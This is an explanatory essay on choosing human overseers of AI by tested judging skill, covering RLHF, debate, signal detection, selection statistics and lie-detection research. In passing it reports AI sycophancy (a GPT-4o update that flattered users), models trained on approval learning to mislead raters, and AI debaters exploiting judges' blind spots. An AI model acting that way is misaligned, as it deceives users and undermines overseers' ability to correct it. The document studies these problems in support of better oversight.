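# Choosing human overseers of AI by measured judging skill rather than credentials

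## What does it mean to choose an overseer by judging skill?

People judge the work of AI systems at every stage of development. As Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*, people curate the training data, say which of a model's answers they prefer, audit the system and monitor it while it carries out tasks. An overseer is a person whose verdicts on an AI system's outputs are used to train, correct or approve it. "Judge" is a broader term for anyone who gives a verdict on whether a statement, an argument or a piece of work is true or sound, including jurors and proofreaders.

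Developers usually pick overseers by credentials. Choosing by judging skill instead means giving candidates cases with known answers and picking the people who most reliably tell good work from bad. The test estimates judging skill, which is the accuracy a person would show over an unlimited number of cases of a given kind. Real tests are short, so a score always reflects luck as well as skill.

Someone hiring overseers has four signals to go on:

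- Credentials are degrees, licences, job titles, seniority and reputation. They cost almost nothing to check.
- Reasoning tests pose problems with known answers, such as an argument that sounds right but whose conclusion does not follow.
- Calibration tests ask for a level of confidence with each answer. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out right.
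- Track records are a person's scored verdicts or forecasts on earlier real cases.

The track record comes closest to measuring judgment itself. The other measures are easier to collect, but using any of them assumes that it correlates with good judgment, which is an empirical question.

### How human verdicts shape AI systems

Human verdicts enter a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers first collect people's ratings of a set of outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, they adjust the original model until its outputs score highly with the reward model, which is far cheaper than paying people to rate each output. Training directly optimizes only the last of three different things: whether an output is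 correct, whether a person short of time says it is correct, and what score the reward model gives it.

A wrong verdict therefore does more harm than letting one bad answer through. It becomes an example for the reward model, and the final stage of training can magnify the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. In the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the chance that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the gap between their rewards $r$:

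$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

After idealised training, the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before training and $\beta$ is how hard the developers optimise.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a question rests on a false belief, and the model can either agree with the user or correct them. Before training, it does each half the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, which makes the reward gap $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred agreement. With $\beta = 5$, it agrees 88% of the time, so training has turned the raters' mild preference into a strong one.

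Random mistakes do much less damage. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time and err at random the other 40%, the same formula implies that the model ends up giving the correction 88% of the time. Training amplifies errors that consistently lean one way. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in their computational experiments.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of whoever happened to be using the product. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's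 *Flattening Flattery* adds that OpenAI had passed over reports from expert testers about the model's behaviour. The testers and users were doing different jobs, so the episode is not a clean comparison of selected and unselected judges, but it does show that approval from unselected users can teach a model to flatter.

More alarmingly, Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming tasks. Those figures are now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of the result to major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In the forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues still accept that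 optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it.

How much an overseer's judging skill matters depends on the task. Developers don't need human judgment when a computer can check a proof or run a program against a full set of tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Training on approval in such cases removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Better overseers would have fewer weak spots, but errors would still be concentrated in the ones they had.

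Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not check unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues also call it amplified oversight in *Human AI complementarity*. For example, a model might write code that the person judging it cannot tell will run just by reading it. The methods try to reduce such a hard question to easier ones that people can judge reliably, perhaps by giving the judge an AI assistant.

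Debate has done more than any other method to raise the question of who should judge. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, a person reads the exchange and declares a winner, and the developers train both systems to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, the Alaska system has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The traveller only had to recognise which argument went unanswered, without thinking of the passport problem or knowing the remedy. This is easier than finding flaws alone, but the result still depends on a human verdict.

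### Sensitivity, response bias and rare errors

An overseer can err by passing a bad output or by objecting to a good one. Becoming stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and takes no skill. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, measures skill separately from strictness. It assumes that every output gives the judge some impression of how bad it is, and that bad outputs give worse impressions on average, though the impressions from good and bad outputs overlap considerably. Sensitivity, written d′, is the measure of skill: the distance between the average impressions from bad and good outputs, in units of their spread. Response bias is the measure of strictness, and describes how bad an impression must be before the judge objects.

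To calculate d′, take the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and the share of good outputs that the judge flags. Convert each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtract:

$$d' = z(\text{flags on bad outputs}) - z(\text{flags on good outputs})$$

Suppose a moderate judge flags 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, while a strict judge flags 95% and 50%. The moderate judge's skill score is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, and the strict judge's is 1.64 − 0, or 1.64. The two hardly differ in skill, even though the strict judge catches many more bad outputs and so looks like the better overseer.

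| | Moderate judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 80% | 95% |
| Good outputs flagged | 20% | 50% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Accuracy when half of outputs are bad | 80% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy when 1% of outputs are bad | 80% | 50.5% |
| Share of flags that are right when 1% of outputs are bad | 3.9% | 1.9% |

The lower rows show why raw accuracy is a poor guide. In a batch of 10,000 outputs of which 100 are bad, the moderate judge flags 80 of the bad ones and 1,980 of the good ones, so only about 4% of the flags are right. A judge who passes everything without reading it is 99% accurate on the same batch. A developer who ranked candidates by accuracy on ordinary work, where errors are rare, would hire that person ahead of both the others. The share of flags that are right doesn't measure skill either, because it depends on how common bad outputs are. If half the outputs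 were bad, 80% of the same moderate judge's flags would be right.

Real experts can lean heavily toward acceptance. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the outputs of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the outputs. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The formula above gives a d′ of about 1.1 for these pooled rates. Telling the experts to be stricter would probably have raised both percentages. They also caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of those two points off on the rating scale and 55% of those four points off. A d′ therefore describes a judge's skill on a certain kind of case, and the same person will score higher on a test full of large errors.

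The right response bias for an overseer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error could be disastrous and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, the overseer should be strict, even if that causes a great many false alarms. Developers can shift the bias by instruction, or ask for a graded rating and set the cut-off themselves. They cannot get sensitivity by asking for it, so a selection test should measure sensitivity. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal, would apply the same theory to people who judge AI debates.

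### Where the proposal comes from

Irving and Askell, writing from OpenAI, argued that the success of debate depends on whether people are good enough judges, which nobody had established. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Able debaters on both sides help a judge who can follow an argument and will drop a bias once someone points it out. But if a judge happily accepts whatever fits a prejudice, the debaters have a reason to offer more claims that fit it. If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

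Irving and Askell called the threshold model "only intuition" and listed ways it could fail. The zone between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If the threshold is sharp, choosing somewhat better judges could determine whether debate finds the truth or rewards deception. If debate instead improves gradually with the judge's skill, selecting better judges brings a gradual gain, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

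They modeled their proposed next step on research into superforecasters, the people who rank in roughly the top 2% of large scored forecasting tournaments. In the best case, similar research would "find, train, or assemble" what they called superjudges. Two of their questions for social scientists are about finding superjudges.

One question is whether anyone can tell good judges from bad. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of known experts. They did not assume that a good way to filter judges exists, and they wanted any filter examined for biases. In a footnote, they warned that expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill at judging a debate about it.

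Choosing overseers by judging skill also depends on whether that skill carries over from one domain to another. Debate is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked independently, so nobody can score judges on them. Experimenters have to test people on questions that the experimenters know the answers to and the judges don't, then trust that the ability transfers. Knowledge often doesn't transfer between domains. Irving and Askell thought the ability to evaluate an argument might, but they had no evidence that it does.

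Their own trials were informal. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, and one debater lied. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt with questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the format can cause a bad verdict as easily as the judge can.

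Finding enough skilled overseers is also difficult. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people. If a developer wanted 10,000 overseers from the top 2%, it would have to test half a million candidates. A developer could avoid this by having models imitate a few excellent judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two oversight experiments, gives learning from "the most successful judges" as one of its motives.

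Irving has since joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which took up the 2019 questions in its Alignment Project, a research fund that opened in July 2025. The fund's research agenda on human supervision, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, credits Irving and Askell as the inspiration for its problems on systematic human error. It assumes that the model knows more about the task than the people rating it, and that someone could in principle establish the quality of its outputs. The research problem is how to get good training signals from fallible raters, including whether it would help to pool their verdicts, let them discuss a case first, or give them more time. The agenda comes closest to selecting overseers when it suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is poorly calibrated, which relies on one of the four signals and is a milder measure than excluding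 them.

A second part of the agenda calls for testing oversight methods with human participants, who can also stand in for AI systems that are not yet capable enough to play their part. It cites earlier human debates in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous wording or long arguments with a flaw that was hard to find. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had chosen its first 60 projects by February 2026, in fields including cognitive science.

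*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an AISI forum post, raises a difficulty for testing judges. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones, then asks which set of questions that share is measured on. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally meet, but debaters trained against human judges may learn to steer every dispute into that 1%. A score of 99% on ordinary questions would then be worthless. Developers can at least build a test from the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, but, as a commenter on the post objected, they would still need the right answers. The reply was that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers than a single judge, which gives some information about the error rate but no guarantee.

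## How is judging skill measured, and how much does selecting for it gain?

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidates by asking each to judge 30 AI outputs, half of them bad, and keeps the 100 people with the highest scores. The candidates' judging skill averages 65%, against 50% for guessing. The standard deviation of skill across people is 8 percentage points, leaving out the luck that short tests add, so about two thirds of the candidates have a skill between 57% and 73%. These invented numbers are enough to work out how good the 100 people will be at the job.

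### Skill and luck in a test score

A candidate with a skill of 65% might get 22 of the 30 items right on one test and 17 on another. If someone has a probability $p$ of judging each item correctly, and one item has no effect on the next, then the luck in the score on $n$ items has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.65 and $n$ = 30, that is 8.7 points, so luck moves the scores slightly more than skill does. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Variation here means variance, the square of the standard deviation:

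$$\text{reliability} = \frac{8^2}{8^2 + 8.7^2} \approx 0.46$$

A developer won't know the true spread beforehand, but can estimate it by giving the same people two tests with different items. Luck on one test is independent of luck on the other, so the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability. The developer can also subtract the variance expected from luck from the observed variance. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, and $\sqrt{11.8^2 - 8.7^2}$ gives the true spread of 8. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 8.7 points, luck alone would account for all the variation.

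Longer tests are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Lengthening the test from 30 items to 120 would raise its reliability from 0.46 to 0.77, and reaching 0.9 would take about 320 items. These estimates assume that the new items are like the old ones and that candidates don't tire, though they probably would if they answered 320 items in one sitting.

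Plain accuracy is a fair score here only because half the items are bad. A developer who also wants to know how strict a candidate is has less data, because the share of bad outputs that the candidate flags depends on just 15 items. Chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

### What selection gains

The 100 people whom the developer keeps averaged about 86% on the test, but they'll average about 75% on a fresh one, even though their skill hasn't changed. They scored highest partly because they were skilled and partly because they were lucky, and the luck doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The best guess at a person's skill is the average for everyone tested plus a fraction of the person's lead over it, and that fraction is the test's reliability. With an average of 65%, a lead of 21 points and a reliability of 0.46, the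 best guess is 65 + 0.46 × 21, or about 75%.

The same thing happens at the bottom, where the lowest tenth would rise from about 44% to about 55% on a second test without any help. A developer who sent them on a training course between the two tests would probably think the course had worked.

The average gain in skill from selecting is

$$\text{gain} = i \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \text{true spread}$$

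The selection intensity, $i$, is the average test score of the people selected, measured in standard deviations above the average of everyone tested. If scores follow a bell curve, $i$ is 0.80 for the top half, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.42 for the top 2%. The square root of the reliability is the correlation between test scores and skill. Selecting the top tenth with a 30-item test gains 1.75 × 0.68 × 8, or about 9.5 points.

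| Items per candidate | Share kept | Average skill of those kept | Test verdicts per overseer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Top half | 69% | 60 |
| 30 | Top tenth | 75% | 300 |
| 120 | Top tenth | 77% | 1,200 |
| 30 | Top 2% | 78% | 1,500 |
| Unlimited | Top tenth | 79% | – |

Returns diminish quickly as the test gets longer. The first 300 test verdicts per overseer add 9.5 points, and the next 900 add fewer than 3. A sensible developer would probably give everyone a short test and then give only the promising candidates a longer one.

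Selecting for judging skill gains little if people hardly differ in it. If all 1,000 candidates had a skill of exactly 65%, the top tenth would still score about 80% on a 30-item test by luck, or about 73% on a 120-item test, but would average 65% afterwards. A longer test reduces the overestimate but can't create a gain. Even with a true spread of 2 points, picking the top tenth with a perfect test would gain only 3.5 points. The true spread is therefore the first thing to find out about any judging task. The dispute over lie-detection "wizards", people said to spot lies almost without fail, is largely about whether that spread is above zero.

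### Selecting judges or adding them

Instead of looking for better judges, a developer can ask several ordinary ones and go with the majority. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

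In the running example, a majority of five unselected judges, each right 65% of the time, would be right about 76% of the time, nearly the same as one selected judge at 75%. Selection takes 300 test verdicts once, while a panel takes four extra verdicts on every case, so selection takes fewer verdicts in total after 75 cases. This ignores the work of building the test, which may be large. Using both methods, a majority of five selected judges at 75% would be right about 90% of the time.

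How skill is spread within a panel also matters. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on the trade-off between group size and members' competence, recounts a 1956 theorem of Hoeffding's on this point. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. Two perfect judges and one who is right only 10% of the time have the same average skill, but their majority is always right. The paper warns against crediting this to diversity, since the two perfect judges already form a majority. The example does suggest that a developer gets more from a few excellent judges than a panel's average skill would indicate.

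The weak point of Condorcet's theorem is its assumption that voters judge independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why a secret ballot isn't enough to make them independent. People who never speak to each other still see the same evidence, share a language and methods, and may sit in the same noisy room. Evidence that misleads one of them has probably misled the others.

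Suppose that five judges are again right 70% of the time overall, but that a fifth of their cases are traps, such as a fluent argument with a well-hidden flaw. Each judge is right on 80% of the ordinary cases and 30% of the traps. The majority is then right on 94% of the ordinary cases but only 16% of the traps, so it is right 79% of the time overall instead of 84%. Adding more judges never raises this above 81%, because a larger panel is more likely to get the traps wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which shared circumstances make its members less than 50% likely to be right.

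A rough way to express the loss is the effective number of independent judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In the example with traps, $\rho$ is 0.19. The five judges are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$, or about 5. The formula can mislead because panels with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits that point to Kaniovski (2010).

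Panels of AI judges are an extreme case of correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

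The best single model did as well as the panel on that set and much better on a second set of sentences, at 84.2% against 77.7%. Kohli chose the best model using the same items that measured its accuracy, which inflates its score, but with 1,000 items chance shifts a score by only about one point. Weighting the models' votes by their accuracy didn't close the gap, and neither did other established ways of combining them. Kohli also reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for the human annotators, which suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do, though they probably still overlap a good deal.

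Selection can improve a panel's accuracy on traps when adding judges can't, provided that some people see through them. If the developer found five judges who were each right on 60% of the traps instead of 30%, their majority would be right on 68% instead of 16%. Once each judge is right on more than half the traps, adding judges helps again. There is also a case for choosing people whose mistakes differ, since a developer who simply takes the top scorers might end up with people who all think alike. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can become more accurate when errors in one group tend to go with correct answers in another, even if some voters are poorly informed.

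### What a sound test needs

A test can identify people who see through traps only if it contains traps. Its items have to resemble the cases that overseers will meet. A test full of large errors, which the *EduPanel* experts caught more easily than small ones, might rank people on a skill that the job seldom requires. The items also can't be too easy or too hard, because the developer can't learn who is better from an item that everybody gets right or nobody does.

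The answer key also has to be right. If it is wrong on a random 10% of the items, a perfect judge would score 90%, and the differences in score between good and bad judges would shrink by a fifth. In the running example, the selected tenth would have an average skill of 73% instead of 75%, a tolerable loss. Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous. If the experts who wrote the key share a misconception, candidates who also hold it gain marks and candidates who know better lose them. The developer would be selecting for the blind spot that the overseers were supposed to cover. Planting errors in sound outputs avoids part of this problem, because whoever planted an error knows where it is. Other methods estimate skill without a key, but they need their own assumptions.

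The developer should fix the cut-off and the scoring rule before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the developer could easily try several cut-offs, or drop a few awkward test items, and keep whichever version makes the chosen group look best. Much of that group's apparent advantage would then be luck. A fixed cut-off also prevents managers from accepting a candidate who narrowly failed but has an impressive CV, which would bring credentials back into the selection.

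After selecting, the developer should test the chosen people again on fresh items, because someone who happened to know an answer the first time will still know it, and answers leak. A retest of 100 people on 30 items each yields 3,000 verdicts, enough to estimate the group's average skill to within about 1.6 points. An average of 75% would confirm the forecast, while 65% would mean the first test had selected only for luck. Individual scores remain noisy, so the retest is a much better check on the selection method than on any one person.

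After they are hired, overseers get tired or bored, or learn that nobody checks their work, and the AI system's mistakes change as developers update it. Seeded items, which are cases with a known answer mixed into a judge's ordinary work, are meant to catch the resulting drift in accuracy, but they do so slowly. If an overseer gives 600 verdicts a week and one in twenty is on a seeded item, the developer gets 30 scored verdicts a week, and chance gives the weekly score a standard deviation of about 8 points. A fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% could easily be mistaken for a bad week. Over four weeks, the standard deviation drops to about 4 points and the fall is fairly clear. Seeded items must also look like the rest of the work, or overseers will save their effort for the ones they recognise.

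### What hiring research adds

A test of judging is what psychologists who study hiring call a work sample: the candidate does a piece of the job, and someone scores it. Researchers have compared work samples with other ways of choosing staff for decades. Their usual measure is validity, the correlation between a candidate's standing on some predictor and later performance in the job. The standard summary was for a long time one that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett and colleagues revised it in 2022, and most of the estimates fell. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the two side by side:

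| Predictor | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Level that about nine in ten settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Validity replaces √reliability in the gain formula. If a developer picked the top tenth by a measure with a validity of 0.33, and the spread in performance were still 8 points, the gain would be 4.6 points. With a validity of 0.07, it would be 1 point. The running example gained 9.5 points because it assumed that the test measured exactly the skill the job needs and that luck was the only source of error, which isn't true of real tests.

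Other research also finds that experience predicts job performance only weakly. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 samples with 11,785 people and found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and performance in the job. Counting only experience relevant to the new job raised the correlation to 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started, although few studies examined this.

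This evidence is indirect for choosing overseers. Performance is mostly measured by a supervisor's overall rating, which covers teamwork and effort as well as accuracy, and a supervisor may never learn which of an employee's verdicts were wrong. Work samples and knowledge tests also suit only candidates who already have some training. Irving and Askell want any filter to be examined for bias, and that concern applies here. In figures collected by Sackett and colleagues, some of them from people who were not applicants, White candidates outscore Black candidates by 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.54 on job knowledge tests. Years of experience show a gap of 0.49, so selecting on experience instead wouldn't avoid the problem.

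Psychologists still disagree about the 2022 figures. The argument is over range restriction. A firm that hires on a test employs only people who did well on it. Their scores are bunched together, so the correlation between score and performance comes out lower among employees than it would among all applicants. The simplest correction, for people hired on the test itself, is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

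where $r$ is the correlation among employees and $U$ is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. A correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if applicants' scores are spread 50% more widely, but only 0.26 if the difference is 6%.

The older research took its values of $U$ from studies that tested applicants and followed up those who got the job. But about 80% of studies tested people already in the job, whom their employers had usually hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues argue that these people's scores are hardly bunched, and that the large correction therefore inflated the results. Where they had no sound estimate of $U$, they made no correction.

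Critics replied that this replaces one error with another. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* describes most of the new estimates as basically uncorrected. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the ranking mixes corrected and uncorrected validities, so a gap between two predictors may come from the corrections rather than the predictors.

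The data on mental ability tests mostly favour small corrections. An influential 1983 analysis estimated that applicants' scores were spread about 50% more widely than employees' scores. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, repeated the method on a newer set of about 38,000 people and got 6%. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found that corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. They attribute this to employers using degrees as a stand-in for ability, which means the applicants for a given job are already much alike. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answer that most of Bobko's objections have nothing to do with the rule of leaving doubtful cases uncorrected. Bobko's complaint about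 uneven corrections still has some force when two predictors are close, such as job knowledge tests and work samples, whose order switched between the 1998 and 2022 estimates. It matters much less when comparing either of them with years of experience, because that gap is wide in both sets of estimates.

Range restriction also affects research on judges. Suppose researchers give a reasoning test to professionals whose employers already screened them for reasoning, and find that scores barely predict who catches errors. The test might still work well on a broader pool of candidates. But the weak correlation is the relevant one for a developer who recruits only from those professionals.

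## Are some people reliably better at detecting lies?

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people can tell lies from truths. In most experiments, volunteers lie or tell the truth on camera, for example about their opinions, and other people watch the recordings and say who lied. The experimenters know who lied, so they can accurately score how well the viewers judge. They usually make half of the statements false, so guessing scores 50%.

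*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, each lasting just under a minute. Accuracy averaged 54%. People recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they leaned toward believing what they heard. The average d′ was 0.24, compared with about 1.1 for the experts who looked for planted errors in *EduPanel*.

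About 2,800 of the judges had jobs in which people lie to them, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors. In 19 studies, professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the professionals did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations. The margin of error was from 0.105 worse to 0.055 better, so any advantage is probably small. Across all the studies, professionals believed 52% of statements and other people 56%. Working with liars may make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, though when both groups judged the same statements, the gap in suspicion was small enough to be due to chance.

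*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled studies of other traits that might predict skill at detecting lies. Confidence, age, education and experience were all weakly correlated with accuracy, ranging from −0.08 for experience to 0.05 for confidence. A developer who knew all four facts about a candidate would learn almost nothing from them about how well the candidate could spot lies.

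### How much people differ

An average of 54% could still hide a few people who are right 80% of the time. In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, of 247 samples, to find out how much judges really differ. The spread due to luck shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when each person judges $n$ statements, from about 12.5 percentage points for 16 statements to 5 points for 100. Bond and DePaulo related the spread of scores in each sample to the length of its test with a straight line:

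$$\text{observed spread} = a + b \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On an infinitely long test, $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be zero and luck would not affect scores, so $a$ estimates the true spread in skill. The estimate is 0.80 percentage points, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.47. If the true spread is 0.80 points, nearly four fifths of people have a skill between 53% and 55%.

People differed much more in their readiness to believe others, with a true spread of 5.1 points. Speakers differed even more in how honest they looked, whether or not they were lying; the true spread was 11.6 points. The verdict in a lie-detection experiment therefore depends more on the speaker than on the judge.

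If the true spread is 0.80 points, keeping the top tenth of scorers on a 30-item test would raise accuracy by about 0.1 point, according to the selection-gain formula. At the upper end of the interval, the gain would be 0.4 points.

The best judges in these studies averaged 75.7%, slightly below the 76.4% that the luckiest judges would have averaged if everyone had exactly the same skill.

The estimate of 0.80 may be somewhat too low. Luck and skill add as variances, not as standard deviations, so the observed spread follows a curve that flattens as tests get longer. A straight line fitted to short tests will therefore meet the axis below the true value. For example, if the true spread were 3 points, a line through the expected values for 16 and 50 statements would give an $a$ of about 0.9.

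The best judges' scores don't show whether the spread in skill is 0.8 points or 3, because on a 16-statement test the larger spread would raise the top scores by less than a point. They are, however, good evidence against a much larger spread. If it were 8 points, as in the last section's running example, the best judges would have averaged about 81%. Even with a spread of 3 points, choosing the top tenth on a 30-item test would raise accuracy by 1.6 points, which is a small gain for 300 test verdicts per overseer.

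*Methodological issues in meta-analyzing standard deviations* (Pigott and Wu, 2008) comments on the method of pooling standard deviations, which is less familiar than pooling averages, as meta-analysts normally do. A standard deviation calculated from 40 people's scores is itself uncertain by about 11%, which is a problem when most of the spread in scores is luck and the researcher wants to measure the rest. Bond and DePaulo's reply, also titled *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), answered both this comment and one from Maureen O'Sullivan, the psychologist who has argued most persistently that expert lie detectors exist.

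### The search for wizards

O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for work on facial expressions, looked for exceptional individuals rather than measuring how much ability varies. They tested about 12,000 people, most of them professionals, and by 2004 had found 29 "wizards" of lie detection. Each of their three tests used recordings of ten people. In one, men described an opinion that was or wasn't their own; in another, men denied a theft; and in the third, women described their feelings. People who reported scoring at least nine out of ten on the opinion test could take the other two, and those who then scored at least eight on one or both counted as wizards.

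Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that luck could explain the result. Someone who guesses has a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine of ten right, so about 130 of 12,000 guessers would pass the opinion test. About one in ten of those would get at least eight right on one of the remaining tests. Guessing alone would therefore produce about 14 wizards. Bond and Uysal's own calculation gave about 15.

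They also tried a model in which everyone's accuracy was again the same, but at the slightly higher level that students show on such tests. It predicted about 70 wizards. A small rise in average accuracy has a large effect because it makes every high score more likely, and a wizard needs at least two high scores. On this model, luck would produce 29 wizards if just 114 people had completed all three tests.

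So 29 is more than we would expect if people were guessing, but fewer than we would expect if everyone was as good as a student and all the high scorers carried on. The count alone can't show whether any wizard had unusual skill. People also reported their own scores on the opinion test, and a few could have misremembered or exaggerated them.

Bond and Uysal allowed that wizards might exist, but they wanted evidence that luck couldn't explain. Researchers would have to retest the apparent wizards on new material under controlled conditions, and judge the results in light of how many people they had screened to find them.

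By the time of *Is Le Mot Juste?* (2013), O'Sullivan had counted 50 expert lie detectors, or "wizards", who had each scored at least 80% on two of the three tests. None was a college student, although researchers had tested thousands of students. If the wizards had simply been lucky, some students should have qualified too. The strength of this argument depends on how many students were tested. At the rate expected from guessing, about two in a group of 2,000 would qualify, so finding none would be unremarkable. In a group of 5,000, about six would qualify, and finding none would be hard to attribute to luck, provided that the students had the same chance to take the later tests.

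A comparison between police officers and therapists among the experts is more persuasive:

| Experts | Lies about opinions | Lies about a theft | Lies about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 police professionals | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| 10 therapists and psychologists | 89% | 61% | 82% |

The high averages don't prove skill, because the researchers picked people for having at least two high scores. But the selection rule didn't determine which test a person would do worst on. If the scores were luck, police and therapists would be equally likely to do badly on any given test. Instead, the two groups' scores differed by 27 points on lies about a theft, which is about five times the standard error of the difference, based on the spreads O'Sullivan reports.

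This suggests that at least some of these people had real skill, but that the skill is narrow. Therapists who were very good at spotting lies about feelings were much worse at spotting lies about a theft, and the reverse was true of the police. A developer couldn't assume that someone good at spotting one kind of lie would be good at spotting another.

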